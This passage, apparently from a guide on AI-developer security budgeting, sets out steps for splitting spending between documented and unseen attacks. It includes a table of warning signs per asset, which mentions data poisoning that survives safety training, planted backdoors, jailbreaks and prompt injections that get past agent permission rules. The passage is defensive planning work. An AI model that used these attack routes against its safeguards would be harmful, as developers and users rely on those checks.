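1. For each asset, write down the worst plausible loss and whether the company could recover from it.
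2. Estimate the yearly loss from documented attacks, using conventional exploitation rates where they apply and the company's own tests elsewhere. This requires good logs. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, a company that can't reconstruct what its agents did can't tell what controlling them is worth.
3. List the possible defenses with their costs and the loss each would prevent. Count a defense's benefit for every asset it protects, since stronger logins may protect email, training data and weights.
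4. Buy the defense that prevents the most loss per dollar, recalculate the remaining losses, and repeat. This is the two-part model's rule extended to more than two choices. Attack-independent defenses compete on the same list.
5. Where the company could recover from a loss and would notice the attack, spend little on anticipation. Pay for monitoring instead, and keep a reserve for responding.
6. Where it could not recover, choose a low and a high estimate for the chance of an unseen attack, and calculate the split for both. If the two splits are close, pick one between them. If they are far apart, pay for a test that could narrow the range, but no more than the information is worth.
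7. Write down in advance what evidence would change the split, and who will check for it.

Inflating the high estimate in step 6 is an easy way to get a bigger research budget. One safeguard is to have people outside the research team set the range and record their reasons, so the company can later check how well they did.

The evidence to watch for depends on the asset.

| Asset | Could the company recover? | Evidence for more anticipation | Evidence for less |
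|---|---|---|---|
| Company systems | Usually | Intrusions by routes that investigators can't identify | Repeated break-ins through known flaws |
| Training data | Only with clean copies and good records | A poisoning attack that survives later safety training | Audits that reliably find backdoors planted as a test |
| Weights | No | A red team that reaches them after the known routes are closed | A red team that still gets in with a stolen password |
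| Model behavior | Partly, since the developer can block a jailbreak but can't take back an answer | Skilled testers needing less time to find a new jailbreak | Public jailbreaks that still work |
| Agents | Depends on what they can do | A new tool, or a test attack that gets past the permission rules | Known injections that still succeed |

Most of the evidence in the last column shows that documented attack routes are still open. That raises the return on ordinary defenses, though it doesn't make unseen attacks less dangerous.

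A year without an attack of the new kind should change the split very little. For the developer that considers 0.2% and 10% equally likely, one such year lowers the chance that 10% is right only from 50% to 47%, and raises the best spending on documented attacks from $3.4 million to $3.5 million. Ten such years would raise that spending to $4.9 million. A single attack would raise the chance that 10% is right to 98% and cut spending on documented attacks to $1.7 million. Waiting for that evidence may cost the developer $500 million, so it should also watch for the same attack at other companies and in its own red-team tests.
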